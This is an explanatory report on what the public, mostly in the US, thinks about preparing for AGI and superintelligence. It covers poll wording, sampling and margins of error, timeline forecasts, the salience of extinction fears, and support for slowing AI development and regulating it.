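# What the Public Thinks About Preparing for AGI, and How to Ask

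## What the public is asked about AGI, and by what methods

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. For several years researchers have asked the lay public, meaning people who do not work in AI or AI policy, when they expect such systems, what they fear from them and what they want governments to do. Most of the evidence comes from polls, many of them funded by advocacy groups or AI companies. Some comes from long interviews, government calls for comment and groups of citizens who study the subject before giving a view. The results vary with how the question is worded, who answers it and what they heard beforehand.

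### AGI, superintelligence and the words pollsters use instead

No agreed test settles whether a system is AGI. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* describes AGI as a system with a general ability, at or above human level, to learn, reason and apply knowledge across many tasks. It adds that people mean different things by "human-level intelligence", which makes claims to have reached it hard to check.

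The disagreement over what AGI means is old. According to *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, a 2024 Scientific American article, the term caught on around the turn of the century among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Earlier visions had included physical skill. In 1970, for example, Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could grease a car. Robots still struggled with laundry and doorknobs, and the common definitions narrowed to what a person can do at a computer. Under OpenAI's charter, a system counts as AGI if it is highly autonomous and does most of the work that has economic value better than people do. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a set of levels from "No AI" to "Superhuman", but did not specify which tasks a system must pass to reach each level. The psychologist Alison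 Gopnik told the magazine that AGI is "a very good marketing slogan" and that general intelligence does not exist in humans or machines.

Definitions of superintelligence differ by a word or two, which can change which systems qualify. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has defined it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The preamble to the institute's Statement on Superintelligence uses "essentially all" instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, uses "all" in its draft treaty. A system that beat everyone at mathematics and programming but managed people badly might meet the first definition and fail the other two.

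Pollsters have often avoided both terms. Zhang (2019) asked Americans about "high-level machine intelligence". In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 US adults about "greater than human level intelligence". Campaigners often say "smarter than humans". The last two phrases don't specify which humans, at what tasks, or by how much, so either could cover anything from AGI to a system far beyond it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a question about "future AI systems", which specifies no level of ability.

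Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults released by the Future of Life Institute, has the most detailed wording. It defines "expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that pursue complex goals on their own and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Its examples include running a research project from start to finish and carrying out a company's plans over several years. It defines "superhuman AI" as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, with examples that include designing better AI. These terms are close to AGI and superintelligence, but the definition of expert-level AI includes autonomy, whereas Stanford HAI's definition of AGI covers only ability. Respondents who would welcome a brilliant tool but not an independent agent therefore have to answer about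 the agent.

### Three meanings of preparing

"Preparing for AGI" can mean what a person does, such as learning to use AI tools, choosing a different trade or saving money. It can also mean what a government does, such as testing systems before release or supporting people who lose their jobs, or what states agree among themselves.

Most poll questions about policy concern a single government. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 US adults on September 24–28, 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Interviewers asked how important various aims should be in the US government's approach to AI. About eight in ten respondents wanted the government to prioritise protecting US workers and keeping AI under human control.

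Agreement between states on AI has recently become a topic of active discussion. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed leaders' calls for pacing and coordination that September but wanted practical solutions. Days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded to a joint statement by heads of state, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute indicates how far such an agreement might go. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

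A person's answer about one kind of preparation is poor evidence of their views on another. Someone may want a treaty but change nothing at home. Asking whether "AI development" should slow down also doesn't specify who would slow down. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Someone who believes that could reasonably support a joint halt but oppose a national one, and a single question about slowing down wouldn't distinguish between the two.

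### Four ways of asking

Pollsters ask hundreds or thousands of people the same questions, while interviewers talk at length with far fewer. In an open consultation, a government publicly invites anyone to submit views; in the United States this is often a "request for information" or a comment period. A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen by lottery who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgement.

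The methods differ first in who answers. The strictest polls use a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of being invited. Quinnipiac University Poll generates random telephone numbers, so nobody can volunteer. Pew Research Center's *2026 NPORS Methodology Statement* (2026) describes a postal version, in which the survey firm SSRS drew 19,860 households from a list of the country's occupied residential addresses and mailed each a letter with two $1 bills visible through the envelope. Many online polls instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. Open consultations have no sample. People decide whether to respond, and those with strong views or a financial interest are more likely to do so. Interviewers usually choose a varied group of people, since twenty or thirty conversations cannot yield a national percentage. Organisers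 of a mini-public start with a lottery, although those selected can decline.

What respondents learn beforehand varies even more. Respondents to the Bryson Gillette poll read the two descriptions above before the main questions. They also read that named companies were building such systems, that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, and that critics warned of "extreme risks" while proponents promised "enormous benefits". They had therefore just read a few paragraphs on the subject when they answered, which most Americans have not. In a mini-public, the briefing can last for days, and participants can question experts. People who write to a consultation may know the subject from their work or may have read only a campaign email.

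Methods also differ in the form of answer they collect. Pollsters rely on closed questions, often forced choices between stated alternatives. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Two percent volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, an answer the question did not offer. Others may have thought the same but picked one of the two options. Interviews avoid this problem because people choose their own words. *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, by Slingshot Strategies, a polling firm promoting its spoken-answer surveys, argues that multiple choice would "flatten" contradictions and mixed feelings "into a single data point". But someone then has to sort the spoken answers into categories. Consultations produce documents, from a single line to a legal brief, and mini-publics usually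 produce recommendations.

### Sampling, weighting and the margin of error

Only a poll comes with a margin of error. Suppose a pollster interviews *n* people, each picked at random from the whole population, and half of them say yes. Repeated polls of the same kind would scatter around the true figure with a standard error of 0.5/√n. In 95 polls out of 100 the result would fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, and 1.96 × 0.5 gives the simple formula for the margin:

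margin = 0.98/√n

For 2,000 people the formula gives 2.2 percentage points, and for 1,007 people 3.1. Halving the margin takes four times as many interviews.

Samples never match the population exactly, so pollsters weight them. If adults under 30 make up 20 percent of the population but only 10 percent of the sample, each of their answers counts twice and everyone else's counts about 0.89 times. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes a poll weighted to match the government's Current Population Survey, as well as turnout and vote choice in the 2024 presidential election.

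Weighting can remove a bias, but it costs precision, because the result now leans on a few people whose answers count for more. Statisticians express the cost as a design effect, the factor by which weighting and other features of the sample inflate the variance. A common approximation divides the average of the squared weights by the square of the average weight. For the under-30s example that gives 1.11. The margin then grows by the square root of the design effect:

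margin = 0.98 × √(design effect)/√n

*Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, reports a margin of error of 4.0 points. The formula for a simple random sample gives 3.1, so the pollster has evidently allowed for weighting. Squaring the ratio of the two margins gives a design effect of about 1.7. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults, reports both a margin of 3.48 points and a design effect of 1.67, so readers can check the method against it. The simple formula gives 2.7 points, and multiplying that by the square root of 1.67 gives about 3.5. The survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people.

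The same arithmetic works on other polls that report only a margin, among them CBS News (2026), a survey by the polling company YouGov.

| Poll | Field dates | Sample | Simple formula | Reported margin | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | Sept 29–Oct 5, 2025 | 2,000 adults | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| CBS News | May 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,320 adults | 2.7 | 3.48 | 1.67 (stated) |
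| *Trump and AI* | Sept 15–16, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 3.1 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Labow | Sept 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

Bryson Gillette also weighted its sample, but its reported margin of 2.2 points is what the simple formula gives without allowing for weighting, so the true uncertainty is larger. A reported margin may be small only because the pollster left out a source of uncertainty.

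The margin-of-error formula requires knowing each person's chance of selection, and nobody knows the chance that a given citizen would have joined an opt-in survey panel. *Trump and AI* used web panels for its interviews, and YouGov also relies on people who signed up. The margin for such a poll describes how much the result would vary if the pollster repeated the survey with similar panellists. It measures the distance from the public's view only if panellists, once weighted, think like everyone else of the same age, schooling and vote. That assumption seems doubtful for AI, since people who take surveys online probably use AI tools more than other people do. More interviews would not help, because a larger panel can be wrong in the same direction.

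Probability samples have a milder form of the same problem, since many of the people they reach decline to answer. Marquette Law School Poll (2026) warns alongside its margins of error that sampling error is only one of many potential sources of error. Confusing questions and hasty answers also cause errors, which the margins don't include.

### A prohibition that depends on public opinion

These technicalities would matter legally if governments adopted the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement had 32,214 signatories when thezvi wrote *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* soon after its release.

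The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), says superintelligence "sorely lacks" buy-in and cites the Bryson Gillette poll as proof. But neither the release nor the statement says how to measure buy-in. They don't specify a question, a threshold, a country or a body that would decide.

That poll comes closest to measuring public buy-in. Its analysts counted people as "bought in" if they wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. They counted people as "not bought in" if they wanted the technology never developed, or developed only once someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. These categories suit a snapshot of opinion under present conditions, but they would be a poor test for lifting the ban. Someone who would gladly accept superintelligence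 once scientists agreed it was safe counts as "not bought in", even though their only demand is the statement's first condition. The report also gives conflicting figures for the "bought in" share on expert-level AI, with just under one in ten in its summary and 17 percent on a later page.

People debating the statement mostly did not address the question. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that any concrete version "would not feel nice to sign", and doubted that research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". In replies collected in a post by thezvi, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, agreed that the statement was not a detailed policy and that much work remained. He also recalled colleagues at OpenAI saying that the company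 needed to sell the public on AGI or people would not let it be built. If a polling figure could lift the ban, companies would have a strong reason to campaign to raise it, and opponents to campaign to lower it. A commenter on the post raised the opposite worry, asking whether any technology since fire had public buy-in when it was new.

Later work has described the prohibition in more detail than the conditions for lifting it. Scher and colleagues present their treaty as an example of how the statement's ban could work in practice, and they give numbers for computing power and chips. They would end the halt when AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk, with no requirement for public support. No published proposal appears to include a measure of public opinion for deciding when to lift the ban.

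Even if everyone agreed that the public should decide, anyone who wrote such a rule would have to choose among the methods above. A poll of people who have read two paragraphs could give a different result from a mini-public that has studied for several days, and either result could be presented as the public's view. Sampling error would complicate even a simple numerical rule. If the threshold were 60 percent and a poll of 1,007 people with a margin of error of 4.0 points found 62 percent in favour, the true figure could be as low as 58 percent.

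## What people expect from AGI and how much they worry

Nearly three-quarters of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but far fewer treat it as urgent. In a mid-2026 poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI among their two most important issues.

### Fears for human survival

The higher figure comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll released on September 30, 2026, which the university ran with its schools of computing and business. Thirty-eight percent of US adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 35 percent were somewhat concerned. Fourteen percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all.

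When asked to choose which concerned them more, 52 percent of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents, while 12 percent had no opinion. Some of the 52 percent may also fear autonomous agents.

Most respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Three percent had a lot of trust, 21 percent had some, 29 percent had not much, and 45 percent had none. Given four statements about what US companies should do, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Ninety-one percent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails, and 86 percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

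People can be very concerned that AI could wipe out humanity even if they think it unlikely. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll that asked about likelihood. The magazine surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, and 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a larger share for a milder question, with about two-thirds seeing at least a moderate risk. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, attributed what appears to be the same poll to Politico.

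Timing may explain part of the difference. In September 2026 even the leaders of companies developing the most advanced AI were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, as Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The Argument's poll came before these warnings, while the Politico, Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls came after. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports another September poll, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

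Landymore takes the Politico result to mean that Americans believe what AI leaders have told them. The poll was taken only after the leaders' warnings, so it cannot show that they changed anyone's mind, and answers to a question Quinnipiac repeated suggest they did not change people's general outlook. In September, 53 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34 percent expected more good, which the pollsters describe as little changed from results released on March 30.

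### Hopes for medicine and fears for jobs

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the broadest list of hopes and fears. It used two surveys to ask whether AI would have a positive or negative impact on 13 areas over the next ten years. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive impact than a negative one, by 57 percent to 16. Government services came closest to an even split, with 24 percent positive and 31 percent negative. Jobs were at 12 percent positive and 58 percent negative, and personal privacy at 6 and 69. Seven areas were in the survey of February 17–March 20 and six were in the survey of June 16–July 19, so small differences in rank mean little.

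People who use AI more think better of it. In the summer survey, among those who had used it many times or almost daily in the past month, 29 percent expected it to have a positive impact on the country and 29 percent a negative one. Among people who had not used it at all, 9 percent expected a positive impact and 54 percent a negative one. This pattern doesn't hold across age groups, so using AI may not be what makes people approve of it. Adults under 30 use AI more than those over 65, but 47 percent of them expect a negative impact, compared with 30 percent of the older group. People who already like AI may choose to use it more.

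Experts share the public's hopes for medicine but few of its other doubts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents two 2024 Pew surveys, one of 5,410 US adults and one of 1,013 experts drawn from authors and presenters at AI conferences. Eighty-four percent of the experts expected AI to improve medical care over 20 years, compared with 44 percent of the public. Seventy-three percent of experts and 23 percent of the public expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs. The two groups agreed about elections, where 11 percent of experts and 9 percent of the public expected a positive effect.

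*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an index that Axios and the polling firm CivicScience built from the answers of more than 7,300 adults surveyed on October 1–26, 2026. Respondents expected AI to speed up economic growth but did not expect it to bring jobs. Overall sentiment was slightly negative, at 42 out of 100.

### Dates, and what they are dates for

Few of the 2026 polls ask the public when AGI will arrive, though the Bryson Gillette poll of 2025 has a section on timelines. Researchers more often ask about a narrower milestone. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published it. According to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff answered mostly the same questions in August 2026.

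A second comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel that includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey conducted from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The institute asked in what year an AI model will succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. It also asked about AGI itself.

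| Milestone | Lay public | Specialists | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% expect it | 91% of Anthropic staff expect it | Sacher and colleagues |
| AI can do at least 80% of the respondent's own current work by 2030 | 5% of US workers expect it | Over half of Anthropic staff expect it | Sacher and colleagues |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Median 2037 | Median 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters) | Forecasting Research Institute |
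| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | – | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

Specialists expect faster progress than the public does on every milestone for which there are figures for both groups. But the answers depend at least as much on which milestone a survey asks about as on who responds. In one survey, 39 percent of Americans expect a Nobel-level discovery from AI by 2030, but only 5 percent of workers expect AI to be able to do most of their own job by then. Both can be right, because AI could be brilliant enough in one field to make such a discovery and still lack the range of skills a job requires.

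The panel's definition of AGI is harder to meet than either of the other two. The institute asked about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. A footnote to the same article defines AGI differently, as a system that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

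The years 2050 and 2047 also come with a condition that is easy to drop. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and 2050 is the median date only if that happens. The chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. It reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent. The experts' conditional chance is 50 percent in 2050 and 75 percent in 2065, so the even-odds date is around 2057. (This treats the medians as one person's beliefs, which is only roughly right.)

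Panellists were also predicting what other panellists will agree on, which may lag behind what AI can do. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel, readers say the institute had misinterpreted a question of this type, and thank it for revising its report.

Some of the public's forecasts don't fit together well. At the start of the spring survey, the best AI model could complete 90-minute software tasks with 80 percent reliability. The public's median forecast was that this would double to three hours by the end of 2026, close to the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, an Anthropic model had reached three hours and six minutes. Yet the public's median date for reaching eight hours, which would take less than one and a half doublings from three hours, was 2037. People seem to have made a sensible short-term guess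 and then chosen a date for eight hours that felt far enough away.

Forecasts of economic growth raise a similar puzzle. According to the Korean summary, the Anthropic researchers fed people's answers about AI into an economic model, which gave US growth in 2030 of 5.4 percent for the median member of the public and 17.1 percent for the median staff member. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, reports that when researchers asked for the growth rate directly, the median member of the public, the median economist and the median AI company employee all expected 2.5 percent. Either people do not work out what their beliefs about AI imply for growth, or the model overstates the growth those beliefs imply.

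Sacher and colleagues found that in both of their groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups appear to agree on how automation affects jobs but differ over how much automation is coming. Anthropic's staff may know more about that, but their employer also benefits if they are right.

Even careful summaries can misreport comparisons between experts and the public. According to the highlights of Stanford HAI's report, experts expect generative AI to assist 80 percent of US work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10 percent. But in the chapter, the experts' median is 18 percent and the gap is 8.2 points, so the 80 must be a misprint.

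### How worry has changed since 2019

Zhang and Dafoe's survey of 2,000 Americans, published in 2019, gives an early baseline. Respondents judged the likelihood and impact of 15 global risks, including terrorist attacks and water crises. On average they gave harmful consequences of AI a 45 percent chance, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest on the list. They rated only a failure to address climate change lower on impact. They also supported high-level machine intelligence less than AI in general, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

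Later researchers mostly asked other questions, so evidence of the trend since then is patchy. Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University surveyed nearly 500 Americans in March 2021 and a similar number in April 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. *What does the American public really think of AI?* (2024) reports that the second group believed more strongly that AGI was possible and more firmly opposed giving it human rights. Both groups weakly favoured building it. The researchers had to change survey platforms between the two rounds, so some of the change may reflect differences in who answered.

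Rethink Priorities has tracked worry more directly, asking US adults how much they worry about AI's impact on their lives and society. It compares surveys using the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person from the later survey reports more worry than one from the earlier survey, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no change. The figure was 0.59 between April 2023 and early 2025, a modest rise, but only 0.51 between the summer of 2024 and early 2025. In the latest round, which surveyed about 5,600 adults in February–April 2025, over half reported little or no worry, with 37 percent worried "only a little bit" and 19 percent not at all.

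Other series suggest that opinion has since become slightly more negative. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 50 percent in 2025. The 2026 figure has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the rise since 2025 could be noise. *52% of Americans now more concerned than excited about AI* (Knight, 2026) gives the 2021 figure as 37 percent, so the longer rise is clear. Gallup's survey with Bentley University (2026) found that attitudes became less favorable in 2026 after improving for two years, most of all among young adults. That two-year improvement is hard to reconcile with the rise in worry that Rethink Priorities measured over part of the same period, though people may have found AI both more useful and more worrying.

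The two Annenberg surveys are the best test of short-term change, because 1,241 people took part in both. Between late winter and summer 2026, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the United States went from 42 to 39 percent, well within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent. Opposition rose by about as much among the people who took both surveys, so a change in who answered is unlikely to explain the increase.

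Specialists' views have shifted more than the public's. The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists have twice predicted AI's importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. Over nine months, the average prediction rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

### Why so few people make AI a priority

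Polls need a separate question to measure salience, meaning how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent listed AI as one of their top two issues. 25 percent of voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI as important.

Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had almost no bearing on whether a voter called AI a top issue. If 25 of the 27 percent who expected extinction left AI out of their top two issues, then about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and made AI a priority, or around 7 percent of those who expected extinction. The other 4 percent of voters who made AI a priority were between 5 and 6 percent of everyone else. Rounding makes both figures rough. Most voters who called AI a top issue did not expect extinction,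 so they must have had other reasons.

The Argument's title goes too far in saying these voters "don't care". Each voter can pick only two issues, and may pick rent and medical bills while still caring about others.

The extinction answers may be non-attitudes, which people make up on the spot because a pollster has asked. Re-interviewing the same people helps to test this. If everyone improvised, their answers on two occasions would be unrelated. If each answer is a steady opinion plus random error, the correlation between the two interviews equals the share of the variation that comes from steady opinion. The Annenberg researchers found a correlation of 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.66 for how often people said they used AI. Opinions about AI's impact were thus nearly as stable as reports of using it. However, the 0.64 covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 repeat respondents,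 probably because it leaves out people who answered "not sure". Views on extinction could also be much less stable than views on AI in general.

People whose fears are real could show the same pattern because they feel helpless. A voter who thinks nobody can manage AI has little reason to make it a voting issue. Quinnipiac's figures on company leaders fit this account, as does AP-NORC's finding that few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI. But 86 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards, which suggests that most people still see some point in acting. Seeing no difference between the parties on AI might also explain the pattern without helplessness, since the issue would then give voters little help in choosing a candidate.

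People may also rank AI low among their concerns because they expect AGI to be far off. The public expects slower progress than specialists do, and people discount dangers they think are decades away. To test this, a pollster would have to ask the same people when they expect AGI and which issues matter most to them, then check whether those who expect it sooner rank AI higher.

Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs similarly argue that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, after which opinion can move fast. Jain compares this to the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that overturning it was unpopular, but not how badly doing so would hurt Republicans. The Annenberg results offer some support, since opinion moved sharply on data centres, which people can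 see being built, but not on AI's national impact. The comparison fits unemployment better than extinction, because voters could not react after an extinction.

The polls from just before the November 2026 midterm elections do little to settle how people rank AI against other issues. Ortutay and Sanders reported in early October that data centres had taken a prominent role in major races, which is evidence of what candidates were talking about. The Axios index covers the last full month of the campaign, but it measures only how people feel about AI. The Argument's 6 percent predates the September warnings, so the share may have risen since.

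### Views outside the United States

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in many other countries. Stanford HAI's report draws on an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted from March 21 to April 4, 2025. Fifty-nine percent said that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52 percent said such products made them nervous. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, over 80 percent expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and more people were excited than nervous. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia. North Americans and Europeans tended to be more nervous and less excited.

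Attitudes toward AI vary widely within Asia. In India nervousness rose by 14 points in a year, the largest increase in any country surveyed, while excitement rose by 2. Eighty-one percent of Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 32 percent of Japanese and 31 percent of Americans, the lowest figure in the survey. Singaporeans may be more positive about AI partly because they expect their government to regulate it well.

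These comparisons concern AI products, which people may like while dreading AGI. All the figures above on extinction and Nobel-level discoveries come from the United States, and Malaysians who are excited about AI products have not been asked about either. Anthropic's largest population survey, of 51,993 people in late 2025, also covered only the United States, although Anthropic plans to extend it abroad.

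Much of the world is missing even from the surveys about AI products. The Ipsos results include only one African country, South Africa, and omit Pakistan and Bangladesh. A University of Melbourne and KPMG study surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, including Nigeria and Egypt, but it did so online, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* has the widest reach of these projects, with 159 countries and 70 languages, but all its participants already used Claude, the company's AI model. People who are offline or live in rural parts of poorer countries have had almost no chance to say what they think of AGI.

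## What people want governments to do, and whom they trust to do it

Most Americans want AI development to slow down and think the government does too little to regulate it. They agree much less about who should be in charge of the most powerful systems, and many reject every option pollsters offer.

### Slower, but not stopped

In four polls from 2026, between 60 and 71 percent of respondents said AI was moving too fast. The lowest share was in a Fox News poll of voters early in the year, in which a third thought the pace about right (Bevan, *To AI or Not To AI?*, 2026). The highest was in an Economist/YouGov poll in May (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63 percent in a survey of 5,119 adults on February 17–23, which Pew's *Americans and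 AI 2026* (2026) covers more fully. AP-NORC found 64 percent in late September, after leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown. Those calls seem to have changed few minds about the pace, although the two questions may not be fully comparable, since 16 percent of Pew's respondents were not sure.

Someone who says AI is moving too fast may want anything from a slower pace to a ban. CBS News found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Similarly, more people in the Quinnipiac poll chose slowing development than halting it until safety can be evaluated.

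Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll gave high importance to human control of AI and to protecting workers, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and 67 percent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI.

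Democrats are keener than Republicans to slow AI development. Labow reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly. Democrats also worry more about environmental harm, while Republicans care more about economic growth and competition with other countries. But similar shares of each party rated human control, workers and innovation as highly important.

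Support for regulation has so far continued in both parties, even though Republicans now trust AI more than Democrats do. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans were confident. Yet 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated, so a good many Republicans must trust AI and still want strict rules for it.

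### Safety rules and what they might cost

Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who say the government is not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 percent in April 2025 to 74 percent in March 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens from February 17 to March 20, 2026, and offered them three answers. Of these respondents, 65 percent said the government had done too little, 26 percent about the right amount and 8 percent too much. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive impact, 43 percent thought the government had done too little (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 2026). In a May Fox News poll, 77 percent of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026).

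It costs a respondent nothing to ask for more regulation in questions like these. Three other polls named a price:

- The 2025 Axios Harris poll asked people to choose between slow, careful development with later breakthroughs and quick development with some mistakes along the way. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports 77 percent for slow and 23 percent for quick.
- Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities develop more slowly. Nine percent preferred speed with fewer rules and 11 percent were unsure, which leaves 80 percent for the rules, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans.
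- Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

So support for caution was at least as high when the question included a drawback. The Fox News result is the most persuasive of the three because each option had a real attraction. In the Axios Harris question, the slow option would "get it right" and the quick one would bring mistakes, so few people had reason to pick the quick one.

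These drawbacks are all vague, and none would obviously fall on the respondent. A delay to breakthroughs could mean a month or twenty years. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 83 percent of adults called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, more than for any other benefit listed. Some of the same people might hesitate over a safety rule that delayed a cancer drug by ten years. The three results show that Americans will accept slower progress in the abstract, but not that they would accept higher taxes, higher prices or delayed medical treatments for the sake of safety.

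### Jobs and economic preparation

People want their jobs protected about as much as they want AI kept under control. Besides the AP-NORC result, a March 2026 Ipsos poll found that almost 75 percent of Americans thought the government needed to act to prevent job losses from AI, according to a round-up by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026). In the Annenberg survey, 41 percent of employed respondents were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Half of employed Democrats were worried, compared with 32 percent of Republicans.

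In these questions, neither AP-NORC nor Ipsos asked how the government should protect workers or who should pay. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. The government could respond to that concern with a limit on driverless trucks, a retraining course, a basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work) or a public share in the profits of AI companies. He might welcome one of these and resent the others. A limit on driverless trucks is meant to preserve jobs like his, while a basic income would support him if his job disappeared. The wording "prevent job loss" fits preserving jobs better, so the Ipsos figure is weak evidence of support for measures like a basic income.

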